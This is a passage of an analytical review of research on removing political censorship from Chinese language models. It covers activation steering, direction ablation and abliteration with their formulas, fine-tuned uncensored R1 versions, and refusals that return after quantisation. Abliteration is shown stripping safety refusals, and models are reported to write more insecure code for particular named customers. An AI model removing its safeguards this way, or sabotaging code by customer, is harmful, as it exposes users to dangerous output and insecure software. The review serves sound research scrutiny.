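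There are reasons to doubt that state media in the training data explains most of the falsehoods. Waight and colleagues found the effect strongest in Chinese, but the example questions in Casademunt and colleagues' paper are in English. Commercial American models have also memorised some state media. GPT and Claude models correctly completed between 3 and 10 per cent of distinctive 20-word phrases from it when given the first half. They also gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, and in a blind comparison of GPT-3.5's answers, human readers judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75 per cent of the time. Yet GPT-4.1-mini had an average honesty score of 94 on the 90 questions, against 43 for Qwen3-32B. However, Chinese developers may use a larger share of state media, and Waight and colleagues did not test Qwen or DeepSeek.

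A base model, which has been through pretraining but not post-training, offers a way to separate the two causes. Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, tested Qwen3-8B-Base on 31 facts about sensitive subjects. Each fact comes with false alternatives in the style of the party line, and the score is

*m* = log *P*(true sentence) − log *P*(most likely false sentence)

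A positive score means that the model assigns the true sentence a higher likelihood than any of the false ones. The base model's score was positive for 14 of the 31 facts. These included eight of the nine neutrally worded facts, among them the use of troops against protesters in 1989 and the detention of Uyghurs, but only one of the five worded most provocatively.

Sanchez concludes that the model knows the facts and suppresses them as the wording becomes more hostile, but the facts change along with the wording. The neutral sentence on Tiananmen is about the deployment of troops, while the provocative one is about later censorship of the subject, and the model may know the first fact better. With three false alternatives, as in the Tiananmen examples, a model with no preference would pass about one fact in four, so a pass rate of one in five is not evidence of suppression. The paper is also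 inconsistent about the baseline. It gives an average pass rate of 6.5 per cent for random halves of the same set, but 14 out of 31 implies about 45 per cent.

With those reservations, the result suggests that the model already had the central facts and some party-line preferences before post-training, so post-training cannot have caused those preferences. They could come from the training text, from the difficulty of the particular facts, or from other models' answers that Alibaba mixed into its pretraining data.

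*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looks for what post-training changed by training a base model to reproduce the activations of its post-trained version on harmless text, then finding prompts on which the two still differ. For Qwen2.5, sensitive Chinese political topics showed the largest remaining difference of any prompt group. For a Llama 2 pair, the difference on the same topics was below the average for harmless prompts. This is consistent with Alibaba's post-training having changed how the model handles these topics in particular, but it can't show that the change was deliberate or that it consisted of hiding facts.

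Researchers have not yet run both kinds of experiment on the same model. If they gave Qwen3-8B-Base and its post-trained version the 90 questions as plain documents, without mentioning censorship or an unbiased speaker, any falsehoods that both produced would probably come from pretraining. Falsehoods that only the post-trained version produced would come from Alibaba's post-training.

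## Removing censorship by changing activations or editing out a direction

If a model still contains most of the facts it withholds, researchers can remove the censorship without teaching it new facts. They can estimate a direction associated with censorship and change the model's activations along it, which takes much less computing power than further training. Besides no longer refusing political questions, the model should answer them accurately and still refuse to help with fraud or violence.

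### Adding, removing and editing

All the methods start from an activation *h* and a direction *v* of length 1. The simplest form of steering adds the same multiple of the direction to every activation:

*h*′ = *h* + *k* *v*

If the activation is *h* = (2, 1) and the direction *v* = (0.6, 0.8) points towards refusal, the component of *h* along *v* is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Adding *kv* with *k* = −3 changes the activation to (0.2, −1.4) and lowers its component along *v* to −1.

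Ablation subtracts whatever component is present:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*

In the example, it subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along *v* is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

Steering shifts every activation by the same distance, including those for questions the model would have answered anyway, so the differences between prompts remain. Ablation barely moves an activation with a small component along *v*, but it erases the differences between prompts in that direction because it sets every component to zero. The formula that Cyberey and Evans used against skipped reasoning combines the two by resetting the component to a neutral value and then adding a fixed amount.

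An ablation at a single layer may not last, because later layers add their own outputs to the activation and can restore the component. In Qwen3-8B, Frank found attention heads in later layers that strengthen the refusal signal. Abliteration gets around this by editing every matrix that writes to the activation. Such a matrix *W* turns its input *x* into an output *Wx*. The edited matrix is

*W*′ = *W* − *v* (*v*ᵀ*W*)

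and its output is *Wx* − (*v* · *Wx*) *v*, which is the ablation formula applied to *Wx*. If part of a layer would have added (2, 1) to the activation, the edited version adds (0.8, −0.6). The activation is a sum of such contributions, so if none of them has a component along *v*, neither does the activation.

Editing a direction out of a model produces an ordinary set of weights that anyone can share and run with standard software at the usual speed. However, the edit applies to every prompt, while a user can adjust steering or switch it off.

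### Why removing the refusal direction is not enough

Many people run community versions of open-weight models with the refusal direction removed. According to *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026), the makers of these versions estimate the direction from harmful and harmless requests and test the edited model on the same kinds of request. They don't test how removing the direction affects the model's political views.

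*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* finds that abliterated models stop refusing but keep a bias about Taiwan, which varies with whether the question is in Simplified characters, used in mainland China, or Traditional characters, used in Taiwan. Script can have a large effect even without abliteration. On a benchmark the paper cites, Moonshot's Kimi K3 passed all ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in Traditional characters but only one in Simplified. Abliteration removes a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and that direction has no obvious connection to the effect of script.

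The fact test on Qwen3 gave a similar result. Abliteration nearly eliminated refusals in the smaller model but made its answers contradict the facts more often. The usual abliterated model is therefore a poor choice for someone who wants to remove only political censorship, because it loses its safety refusals and can still repeat the party line.

### Steering an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model

The most detailed test of a political direction dates from December 2025, when García-Ferrero and colleagues applied one to Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. This reasoning model uses about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token. The researchers work for Multiverse Computing, which sells modified models, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

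They estimated directions from two sets of prompts. The China set contrasts sensitive questions with general questions about China. The extended set adds 918 sensitive prompts, 1,500 prompts on programming and mathematics, and 2,000 ordinary conversations. The paper says that it also includes harmful requests from the work of Cyberey and Evans, but its counts are inconsistent. The ordinary prompts add up to 4,062, while the paper gives 3,712. The reported total of 5,209 equals the number of sensitive and ordinary prompts, without any harmful ones. The model also refuses harmful requests, so if they were in the refused group, the direction would partly represent safety refusal.

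Activations differ in size from layer to layer, so the same *k* could be a strong push in one layer and a weak one in another. García-Ferrero and colleagues therefore set *k* = α*s*, where α is the strength and *s* is a scale for each layer. For steering away from refusal, the scale is

*s* = |*Q*(*p*) / *Q*(*c*)|

Here *p* is the component of a prompt's activation along the direction, and *c* is the refusal score from the judge model. *Q* is the 5th percentile among the prompts the model answers. If *Q*(*p*) is −10 and *Q*(*c*) is −1, then *s* is 10, and a strength of −0.5 subtracts 5 from every token's component at that layer.

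To choose layers, they rank them by how closely *p* follows *c*, with a penalty when the two have opposite signs. They leave out the deepest 5 per cent of layers, where changes can corrupt the output. A program then tries different numbers of layers and different strengths. For each setting it measures how far the refusal score falls on prompts the model tends to refuse, and how much the steering disturbs 128 conversations in which the model already answers:

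*L* = average of |log *q*′ − log *q*|

*q* is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its original answer, and *q*′ is the same mean under steering. The program picks the setting with the smallest *L* among those that reduce refusal by a chosen amount. It also tried resetting the component to a neutral value first, as Cyberey and Evans do, but plain addition did better every time.

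García-Ferrero and colleagues then tested the steered models on 340 sensitive prompts about China and on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard safety test. "Weighted" and "ridge" in the table refer to the corrections that these researchers add to the difference of means:

| Model | Direction | Layers and strength | Political prompts refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
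| 80 billion | None | – | 92.4% | 99% |
| 80 billion | China set, means | 4 at −0.5 | 33.2% | 81% |
| 80 billion | China set, ridge | 4 at −0.75 | 27.1% | 82% |
| 80 billion | China set, weighted | 8 at −0.25 | 55.0% | 91% |
| 80 billion | China set, weighted ridge | 8 at −0.25 | 47.4% | 90% |
| 80 billion | Extended set, means | 4 at −1 | 58.8% | 92% |
| 80 billion | Extended set, ridge | 4 at −2 | 67.1% | 87% |
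| 80 billion | Extended set, weighted | 8 at −0.25 | 33.7% | 84% |
| 80 billion | Extended set, weighted ridge | 16 at −0.15 | 23.8% | 99% |
| 4 billion, instruction | None | – | 89.1% | 99% |
| 4 billion, instruction | Extended set, weighted ridge | 4 at −0.5 | 32.7% | 55% |
| 4 billion, reasoning | None | – | 81.5% | 98% |
| 4 billion, reasoning | Extended set, weighted ridge | 2 at −2 | 34.7% | 78% |

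With the best direction, the 80-billion-parameter model refused 81 political prompts instead of 314 and refused as many harmful requests as before. The judge counts party-line answers and gibberish as refusals, so the drop in refusals can't come from the model switching to propaganda or producing nonsense.

The best result is an exception among the eight directions tested on this model. With the other seven, the model lost between 7 and 18 of its 99 safety refusals, and larger reductions in political refusals mostly came with larger losses of safety refusals. The best direction acts on 16 layers with a low strength at each. Multiplying layers by strength gives 2.4, compared with 2 to 8 for the other seven, so its total strength was spread more thinly but was not unusually small. This comparison is rough because the scale differs between layers and directions. Since only one direction in eight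 succeeded, and the test used 100 harmful requests, the result needs repeating on other models.

The steered model may also answer too many political prompts. García-Ferrero and colleagues consider a refusal rate of 30 to 40 per cent reasonable for their test, because some of its prompts call for insurrection or for acts with severe legal consequences. The steered model refuses 23.8 per cent, so it probably complies with some requests that they think it should refuse, and JailbreakBench would not necessarily detect this.

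### Effects on other abilities and on accuracy

Steering with the best direction left most of the 80-billion-parameter model's other test scores nearly unchanged:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.7% | 96.1% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 95.7% | 93.9% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| Engineering (MMLU-Pro) | 76.9% | 67.7% |
| Health (MMLU-Pro) | 75.1% | 75.3% |
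| Philosophy (MMLU-Pro) | 73.0% | 69.5% |

The 9-point drop in engineering is the largest on any test in the study, and the paper doesn't explain it. All eight directions lowered this score, so the drop is probably not due to chance. The 128 conversations used to limit side effects evidently didn't represent everything the model can do. The two smaller models kept their general scores but lost many more of their safety refusals.

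None of these tests measures whether the new political answers are true. García-Ferrero and colleagues acknowledge this, and they instruct the judge to ignore factual accuracy. They still claim that the steered models give more truthful answers, and support this with examples. When asked what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, the original model suggested talking about "something more positive". The steered model wrote a detailed timeline of the protests, the martial law order and the killings.

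The timeline is far more informative than the refusal, but it contains serious errors. It has soldiers firing into crowds on 1 and 2 June, but the shooting began on the night of 3 June. It lists the activist Chen Ziming among the victims, although he lived until 2014. It also names Xu Xiangqian, an elderly marshal, as the commander of the 38th Army instead of Xu Qinxian, who refused to lead his troops against the protesters. Steering can get a model to output information it learned in training, but it can't add facts the model never learned or stop it from making up details.

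The same direction can also add censorship. When García-Ferrero and colleagues reversed the sign of the steering strength, the model refused more questions about politics around the world, including whether Britain's health service was collapsing. Refusals of these questions rose from 25 to nearly 50 per cent with little effect on ordinary prompts, and to 72 per cent with a modest effect on them. Pushing refusals towards 100 per cent made the model refuse most ordinary prompts too. The direction therefore isn't specific to China, even though all the sensitive prompts used to find it are about Chinese politics.

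The ten largest entries of García-Ferrero and colleagues' vector make up only 1.9 per cent of its total magnitude, which they also take as evidence that refusal isn't concentrated in a single direction. This doesn't follow, because a single direction can have many non-zero entries, as (0.6, 0.8) does. Their claim would need evidence from ablation experiments like those of Joad and colleagues.

Steering has also worked on a much larger model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In an informal experiment, it cut party-line answers in English from about half to 7 per cent. The effect was much weaker in Chinese, possibly because the Chinese training text leans further towards the official line.

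### How much ablation removed in three models

Frank makes a stronger claim for ablation. In three of four models, he reports, removing the political direction eliminated the censorship and left accurate answers. The three are GLM-4-9B, the distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Human readers labelled 32 answers for each condition, pooled across the models. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

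| Label | No ablation | Political direction ablated | Safety direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive in the Party's favour | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong, off-topic or garbled | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Ablating the political direction raised the share of accurate answers only from 46.9 to 53.1 per cent, a difference of two answers that could easily be chance. The reported labels cover all but one of the answers given before the ablation, so the models refused at most once. Frank also emphasises that no answer described the wrong event after the ablation, but none did before it either.

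These models were a poor choice for testing the removal of censorship. Phi-4-mini is American, and GLM-4 gave mostly accurate answers even in Chinese. The DeepSeek model repeated the party line in Chinese, but this test used English prompts, none of which it refused in Frank's behavioural tests. Ablating its political direction while it answered in Chinese would have been a much better test. The only ablation Frank reports in Chinese is a control, in which removing an unrelated direction left the number of party-line answers at 29 of 64.

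A separate test with 48 prompts per model has the same weakness. Before any ablation, GLM-4 refused five prompts, Phi-4-mini three and the DeepSeek model two. Frank reports that ablating the political direction eliminated all these refusals, and that ablating unrelated directions had little effect. But in Phi-4-mini, ablating a sentiment direction at one layer raised refusals from three to seven. Frank describes this as one changed answer, but it is a net change of at least four answers, and the political ablation could have removed only three refusals in that model.

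The low numbers also limit what he can conclude about cleaning a direction, meaning removing its overlap with mathematics, coding and other subjects. In the DeepSeek model, cleaning made no difference to the refusal rate after ablation. But the model refused so rarely to begin with that ablating either version of the direction could easily have brought the rate to zero.

Qwen3-8B refuses more often, so it is a better test. A direction estimated from Tiananmen prompts reduced refusals on that topic from about 100 per cent to zero. A direction estimated from eight political topics reduced refusals on a broader set of 72 prompts only from 23.6 to about 18.4 per cent, or roughly four fewer refusals. Frank suggests that averaging over several topics dilutes the effect on each one.

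If that is right, one ablation may not be enough to remove censorship across all topics. But García-Ferrero and colleagues had broader success in the 80-billion-parameter model, possibly because they estimated the direction better. They used 1,497 sensitive prompts and weighted them by how the model answered, while Frank used 24 and ignored the answers. A better estimate might have worked on Qwen3-8B too, though the studies also differ in model and method.

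### Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen

Even where ablation stopped Qwen3-8B from refusing, it did not make the model informative. Asked about Tiananmen, the model wrote about Pearl Harbor. Asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period in the 1950s when Mao Zedong invited criticism of the Party, it wrote about Waterloo. The labels for its answers across several ablation strengths were:

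| Label | Political direction ablated (96 answers) | Safety direction ablated (48 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | 39% | 0% |
| Wrong date | 20% | 6% |
| Filler that loses the topic | 14% | 2% |
| Garbled | 19% | 15% |
| Refusal | 0% | 35% |
| Evasive | 1% | 23% |
| Partly factual | 0% | 13% |
| Accurate | 1% | 0% |

Only one of the 144 answers was accurate. Frank writes that 72 per cent of the answers after political ablation gave a wrong event or date, but these two labels add up to 59 per cent. The total reaches about 72 per cent only with the filler included.

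Frank attributes the failure to Qwen3-8B storing facts and censorship along the same direction. Removing the signal that a question is about Tiananmen would then also remove the facts that Tiananmen is in China and that the protests took place in 1989. In the other three models, according to this explanation, the direction carries only an instruction to censor.

The strength of the ablation offers another explanation. Frank's formula is

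*h*′ = *h* − α (*h* · *v*) *v*

A strength of 1 is plain removal. Anything higher reverses the component, and above 2 it also makes it larger, because a component *c* becomes (1 − α)*c*. In the worked example, where the component is 2, the strengths that Frank tested would have these effects:

| Strength | Component afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 (not tested) | 0 |
| 2 | −2 |
| 5 | −8 |
| 8 | −14 |
| 12 | −22 |
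| 20 | −38 |

At a strength of 8, the activation (2, 1) becomes (−7.6, −11.8), far from the (0.8, −0.6) that removing the direction leaves. Frank notes that answers lose coherence at a strength of 20, but he describes all these settings as removing or projecting out the direction.

A large reversal could also explain why the model's wrong answers were events in other countries, such as Pearl Harbor and Waterloo. The direction runs from control prompts about other countries to sensitive prompts about China, so reversing the component moves a question about Tiananmen past the controls, towards events elsewhere.

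Under both explanations, the direction contains information about the topic. If Frank is right, the model should fail to identify Tiananmen even with plain removal, at a strength of 1. If the reversal caused the errors, the model should name the right event at 1 and switch to other events only at higher strengths.

The published results slightly favour the second explanation. Frank says that most refusals persist at a strength of 2, but none of the 96 labelled answers was a refusal, so most of those answers probably came from strengths of 5 or more, which make the reversed component at least four times its original size. He doesn't state the strength used for the labelled answers from the other three models, so Qwen3-8B may have done worse only because it was tested at a higher strength.

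The safety ablation garbled nearly as many answers as the political ablation but never produced a wrong event, so general damage can't explain why the political ablation produced Pearl Harbor. This doesn't rule out the reversal, because the safety direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, not China from other countries. Political questions may also have such a small component along the safety direction that multiplying it by 8 still changes the activations only modestly.

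A new test in the paper's appendix addresses the overlap between the prompts used to choose the strength and those used to measure the effect. For each layer, Frank chose the lowest strength that eliminated refusals on two Tiananmen prompts, then tested it on two others and on eight prompts from a broader set. The lowest strength available was 2, so the test again leaves out plain removal. It also counts only refusals, so it doesn't show whether the model named the right event.

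The appendix also doesn't show that ablation removes refusals, because Qwen3-8B had already answered all ten test prompts without any intervention. After ablation at layers 6 and 24, it refused one of the eight broader prompts. Frank attributes these refusals to highly provocative wording, but the unaltered model had refused none of the eight.

Settling the question would require repeating the ablation at strengths between 0 and 2 and labeling the answers at each strength separately. Another useful test would be to set the component to its average on the control prompts. That average may not be zero, so even simply removing the component can push an activation outside its normal range.

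### What decides whether safety refusals survive

The choice of prompts used to estimate a direction matters, but leaving out harmful requests isn't enough to preserve safety refusals. García-Ferrero and colleagues estimated four directions from questions about China (the China set), and with these the 80-billion-parameter model still lost between 8 and 18 of its 99 safety refusals. This is probably because the model refused most prompts in one group and answered those in the other, so the difference between the groups includes a general readiness to refuse as well as the political subject. Comparing political prompts that the model refuses with harmful ones that it also refuses would cancel much of this general readiness.

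In models such as Qwen3-8B, where the political and safety directions are almost perpendicular, changing one has little direct effect on the other. But the change can still affect both kinds of refusal if it alters a later stage of the model that they share.

Researchers therefore have to measure safety refusals after the edit. Frank writes that his ablations show changing the political direction doesn't disrupt safety behaviour, but none of his tables gives the refusal rate for harmful requests after a political ablation. His evidence is the angles and the answers to political questions.

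Model size may also matter. With the same kind of direction, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model kept all its safety refusals, while the two smaller ones lost 20 and 44 of them. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that larger models represent political and harmful requests more separately than smaller ones do. However, the smaller models were also pushed harder, at fewer layers, and nobody tried the other seven directions on them. Size can't be the only factor, since most directions weakened the large model's safety refusals too.

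Written reasoning could also be part of the explanation. Of the two smaller models, the one that reasons before answering kept about 80 per cent of its safety refusals, and the other kept 56 per cent. Yang and colleagues found that a distilled model's reasoning can support its refusal of a harmful request, but that this support weakened when the model was steered while writing the reasoning.

The program that García-Ferrero and colleagues used to search for the best setting penalizes changes only in conversations that the model already answers, so it doesn't penalize a setting for losing safety refusals. Adding harmful requests that the model refuses would correct this. The researchers also mention conditional steering, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2025. It changes the activations only when a prompt matches a chosen pattern, so a request for help with fraud would pass through the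 original model unless the software misclassified it as a political question.

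## Removing censorship by further training

Ablation can stop a model from refusing, but it doesn't determine what the model writes instead. In several tests, the models then gave party-line answers or invented details. Developers who want a particular kind of answer usually train the model further on examples of it. Since 2025, companies have released several versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen made this way or by methods they describe only in outline. Nearly all the evidence that these versions work comes from the companies themselves.

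### What training changes

In fine-tuning, a program gives the model a question *x* and a chosen answer with the tokens *y₁*, *y₂* and so on. It then calculates a loss:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, earlier tokens of the answer)

The loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to the chosen answer. The program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, then moves on to the next examples.

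Suppose a model has a 0.9 probability of starting its answer to a question about Tiananmen with "Sorry". The chosen answer starts with "In", to which the model gives a probability of 0.05, so the loss on that word is about 3. Each training step raises the score of "In" in proportion to 1 − *p*(In) and lowers the score of "Sorry" in proportion to *p*(Sorry). These factors start at 0.95 and 0.9, and fall to 0.02 and 0.01 once "In" has a probability of 0.98 and "Sorry" 0.01. Training therefore almost stops once the frank answer is very likely. The loss doesn't penalize leaving the old refusal components in place, so the new weights may outweigh them without removing them.

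Abliteration removes one direction from the output of the model's layers. Training can change any weight, so it can alter several mechanisms that cause refusal at once, as well as the content of the answers. If the training examples include written reasoning, it can also stop the model from skipping its reasoning. Developers can include harmful requests paired with refusals, which helps preserve safety refusals. Training can add facts that the model never learned, but it can also add errors or opinions, depending on who writes the answers.

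### R1 1776

Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search service, released R1 1776, the first prominent version of R1 further trained to remove censorship, on 18 February 2025, according to Artificial Analysis' *R1 1776*. The number refers to the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Perplexity started from the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and made the new weights public.

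DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes how Perplexity fine-tuned R1 to remove its censorship. Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and Perplexity built a classifier to recognise text about them in several languages. After discarding prompts that contained personal information, Perplexity selected 40,000 that the classifier marked as sensitive with high confidence. It produced a factual answer to each, with written reasoning in R1's usual style, and trained R1 on these answers.

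A search company would want to remove this censorship because it can block answers to financial questions. eWeek's *Perplexity 1776 Model Fixes DeepSeek-R1's "Refusal to Respond to Sensitive Topics"* reports that when Perplexity asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 restated China's claim to Taiwan and made no financial prediction. R1 1776 analysed the risks, including Chinese export bans and cyberattacks on American firms.

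For its main test, Perplexity used more than 1,000 prompts in several languages. In the model card, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the company says that human annotators and judge models measured how likely each model was to evade a question or sanitise its answer. According to DeepLearning.AI, the results were:

| Model | Censored answers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 73% |
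| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 5% |
| o3-mini | about 1% |
| GPT-4o | 0% |
| R1 1776 | 0% |

The low figure for o3-mini is reassuring because it suggests that few of the prompts ask for something harmful, unlike those in the public set that Naseh and colleagues examined. But Perplexity's set may cover the same 300 topics as the training data. If so, the zero shows that the training worked on those topics and is little evidence that it worked on others.

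Perplexity also reports that R1 1776 reasons as well as R1. The two models' scores differed by a few tenths of a point on three of four public benchmarks. On the fourth, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, R1 1776 scored 79.8 per cent and R1 scored 80.96, a gap of about a third of a problem. All four benchmarks are in English. Microsoft reports in the model card for *MAI-DS-R1*, its own version of R1, that R1 1776 did significantly worse on a Chinese-language mathematics test. Microsoft was promoting a competing model, but the finding is specific enough for others to check.

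### Refusals that returned after quantisation

Rager and colleagues ran their topic crawler on a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, which Perplexity had made from the Llama model distilled from R1. In its original 16-bit format, the model refused none of the political topics they examined, but in an 8-bit format it refused ten groups of them, including Taiwan, human rights, Covid-19 and the Chinese political system. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit model reasoned and described the protests, while the 8-bit model produced no reasoning and apologised.

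The two versions differ only in how precisely they store the weights. Quantisation saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a small number of values. A common 8-bit method stores a weight *w* as the whole number

*q* = round(*w* / *s*)

and recovers it as *sq*. The step *s* is set so that the largest weight in a group becomes 127. For the full R1 1776, going from 16 bits to 8 reduces the weights from about 1,340 gigabytes to 670. Its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists 12 quantised versions, so many people who run the model probably use one.

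Rager and colleagues saw similar censorship through Perplexity's own API. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the API ran a quantised model, although the company had evaluated the unquantised one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

Rager and colleagues' crawler also found no political refusals in the 16-bit model, the version Perplexity had tested, so its result matched Perplexity's. Any fixed list of questions would include Tiananmen, and running Perplexity's own list on the 8-bit model would probably have exposed the problem. Rager and colleagues nevertheless present this as a case where a crawler finds what a fixed list misses.

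They did not establish why the refusals returned. Rounding the weights to 8 bits may have erased part of Perplexity's training, but this can't be the whole explanation. If the largest weight in a group is 0.127, 8-bit rounding takes each weight in the group to the nearest 0.001. If training moved a weight from 0.0202 to 0.0204, both values would become 0.020. The 16-bit format can tell them apart, because its neighbouring values in that range are about 0.0001 apart. However, when training changes many weights by 0.0002, about one in five still crosses a rounding boundary and moves by a full 0.001. The average change across many weights therefore survives, but with a lot of added noise.

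Small rounding errors in the weights would matter most where the model's options were already almost equally likely, which may include the choice of line break that decides whether it reasons. If Perplexity's training left the model only slightly more likely to reason than to skip reasoning on political prompts, these errors could reverse the choice. To test this, researchers could compare the probabilities of the two line breaks in the 16-bit and 8-bit versions. They should also quantise the distilled DeepSeek model that Perplexity started from, to see whether rounding makes it refuse more as well.

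Whichever explanation is right, rounding errors contain no information about Taiwan or Covid-19. The DeepSeek version of the model had refused the same topics, so the refusals most likely came from weights that Perplexity's training had counteracted but not removed. The training still had some effect after quantisation, since the 8-bit model accepted requests about protests and subversive content that the DeepSeek version refused. The result comes from one quantised model, and Rager and colleagues do not report how often it refused each topic.

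### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft released its own version two months after Perplexity. On 17 April 2025, GitHub (2025), which Microsoft owns, announced that the model was available on its platform. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, who introduced the model for Microsoft, describe a much larger training set than Perplexity's. They collected keywords on blocked topics, turned each into several questions and translated the questions into other languages, which produced about 350,000 examples. They added 110,000 examples, nearly a quarter of the full set, about safety and requests a model should decline, taken from the public training data of Tulu 3.

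DeepSeek-R1 itself wrote many of the training answers, with help from Microsoft's internal models, though in its Azure catalogue Microsoft credits only R1 with the reasoning and answers for both sets. To the extent that R1 wrote the answers, the training cannot have taught it new facts about Tiananmen or Xinjiang. It must have made R1 more willing to state what it already knew, much as honesty fine-tuning did for Qwen3. But R1 also tends to give party-line answers. Microsoft mentions filtering the keywords but doesn't explain how it kept such answers out of the training set.

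Microsoft tested the models on about 3,300 prompts in 11 languages. MAI-DS-R1 responded to 99.3 per cent and R1 1776 to 99.1 per cent. The difference is about seven prompts and could easily be chance. MAI-DS-R1's rate was 2.2 times R1's, so R1 responded to about 45 per cent. That is surprisingly high, because Microsoft defines the measure as the share of previously blocked prompts that a model now answers. R1 may have refused some of the prompts only part of the time, or Microsoft may have collected them under conditions different from the test's.

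An internal judge model also rated the answers from 0 to 4, and MAI-DS-R1 scored 1.3 times as high as R1 1776. Hassan and colleagues attribute the gap to "templated responses" in R1 1776, which were factual but sometimes did not address the question. The judge's instructions were about relevance, so a fluent answer with invented details could score well.

MAI-DS-R1 stands out more on safety. Microsoft gave each model 320 harmful requests from HarmBench and used a public classifier to look for harmful content in both the reasoning and the answers. MAI-DS-R1 produced less than half as much harmful content as R1 or R1 1776. When asked for a romance scam script, R1 and R1 1776 each wrote one with a disclaimer that it was educational, while MAI-DS-R1 refused. It also declined to explain how to steal particular cars.

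Further training can therefore make a model refuse fewer political questions and more harmful requests, whereas most of the steering directions tested on Qwen reduced both kinds of refusal. But R1's safeguards were weak to begin with, so there was plenty of room to improve them. Testing the model on harmless requests that sound dangerous would show whether the 110,000 extra examples also made it too cautious.

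### Compression in DeepSeek R1 Slim

The Spanish company Multiverse Computing, whose researchers later steered an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, combined censorship removal with compression. In *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025), the company says it removed more than 300 billion of R1's 671 billion parameters, identified and removed the weights that held political restrictions, and then retrained the model in a process it calls "healing."

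The compression uses tensor networks, which replace a large table of weights with several smaller ones. The simplest case has two:

*W* ≈ *BC*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. *B* and *C* together contain half as many if *B* has 1,024 columns and *C* has 1,024 rows. The standard method splits *W* into a sum of simple patterns and discards the weakest ones, to lose as little accuracy as possible.

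This compression procedure discards weak patterns regardless of what they do, so it doesn't target censorship specifically. Abliteration, by contrast, removes one chosen direction, however strong it is. Compression alone would reduce censorship only if the censorship happened to depend on weak patterns. The compressed model is more efficient because it has fewer parameters, although Tangermann, in *Researchers Hack DeepSeek to Speak Freely About Tiananmen Square*, attributes the efficiency to the removal of censorship.

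Compression could indirectly help remove the censorship. It damages the model, which then needs retraining, and retraining on frank answers would have less of the old behaviour to overcome. But the same retraining might have removed the censorship from the full-size R1. To separate the effects, Multiverse would need to compare four versions of R1: one with retraining only, one with compression and retraining, one with the targeted removal only, and one with all three.

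The company reports only a small loss of accuracy on six general benchmarks. It says that extensive tests found no remaining censorship, but it gives an example instead of a score. It also says that the safety systems are unchanged and that an ethics committee reviews its work, but checking whether the edit affected safety would require counting safety refusals before and after it.

### Retraining Qwen for Western values

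By 2026, companies were applying similar methods to Qwen. Hirundo, an Israeli firm, claims to have cut censored or slanted answers from 89.8 to 2.8 per cent in an edited model it calls "Westernized". It used 500 prompts on 15 topics, and its measure combines censorship, propaganda-style framing and political bias, according to CBS News. Hirundo's white paper describes the method as editing the weights, so it may not involve training on answers.

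Nous Research, an AI laboratory in Texas, trained its model Arete-27B from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors* reports that Nous used 52.8 million tokens of text, a tiny amount compared with Qwen's pretraining. On Nous's own test, the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22 to 1 per cent, about the same as for the Western models it tested.

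The small training set shows that the behaviour is easy to change, but it doesn't establish Nous's conclusion that the bias is a thin layer added late in training. A small set of examples can also teach a model to override a preference that runs through much of the network. The return of refusals in quantised R1 1776 suggests that this sometimes happens. Sanchez also found party-line preferences in Qwen3-8B-Base, before any post-training, although the test covered only 31 facts.

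A Russian news report, *Китайская ИИ-модель Qwen начала ориентироваться на западные ценности после апгрейда* ("Chinese AI model Qwen began to follow Western values after an upgrade"), gives the rest of Nous's results. The 803 test prompts covered free speech, ideology, free markets, education, data protection, democracy and the environment. This range may explain why Qwen's starting figure of 22 per cent is so far below Hirundo's 89.8, since few questions about data protection would draw a party-line answer. Propaganda almost disappeared, but the average score for factual accuracy rose only moderately, from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5.

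### Political slant in computer code

Some companies also want to retrain Chinese models because the models may write less secure code depending on who it is for. According to CBS News, the consultancy Booz Allen found 130 per cent more security vulnerabilities in Qwen's code when it told the model that the project was for the US government. The security firm CrowdStrike found 50 per cent more in DeepSeek's code when the prompt said the work was for an adversary of the Chinese government.

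These increases are relative, so an increase of 130 per cent could mean 23 flaws instead of 10, or 230 instead of 100. The increases also don't show that the developers trained the models to write worse code for particular customers. Political text in a programming prompt might make the code worse as a side effect, by distracting the model or triggering part of its refusal behaviour.

If the refusal behaviour is what makes the code insecure, removing political censorship could also make the code more secure. Otherwise, a model could discuss Tiananmen freely and still write insecure software for an American agency. To find out, researchers would need to give the original and retrained models the same programming tasks, with the customer named as the US government, as another government or not at all. A company that switches to an uncensored version for security reasons should ask for this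 comparison, because counting propaganda answers doesn't measure the security of the code.

### Whether distilled models inherit censorship

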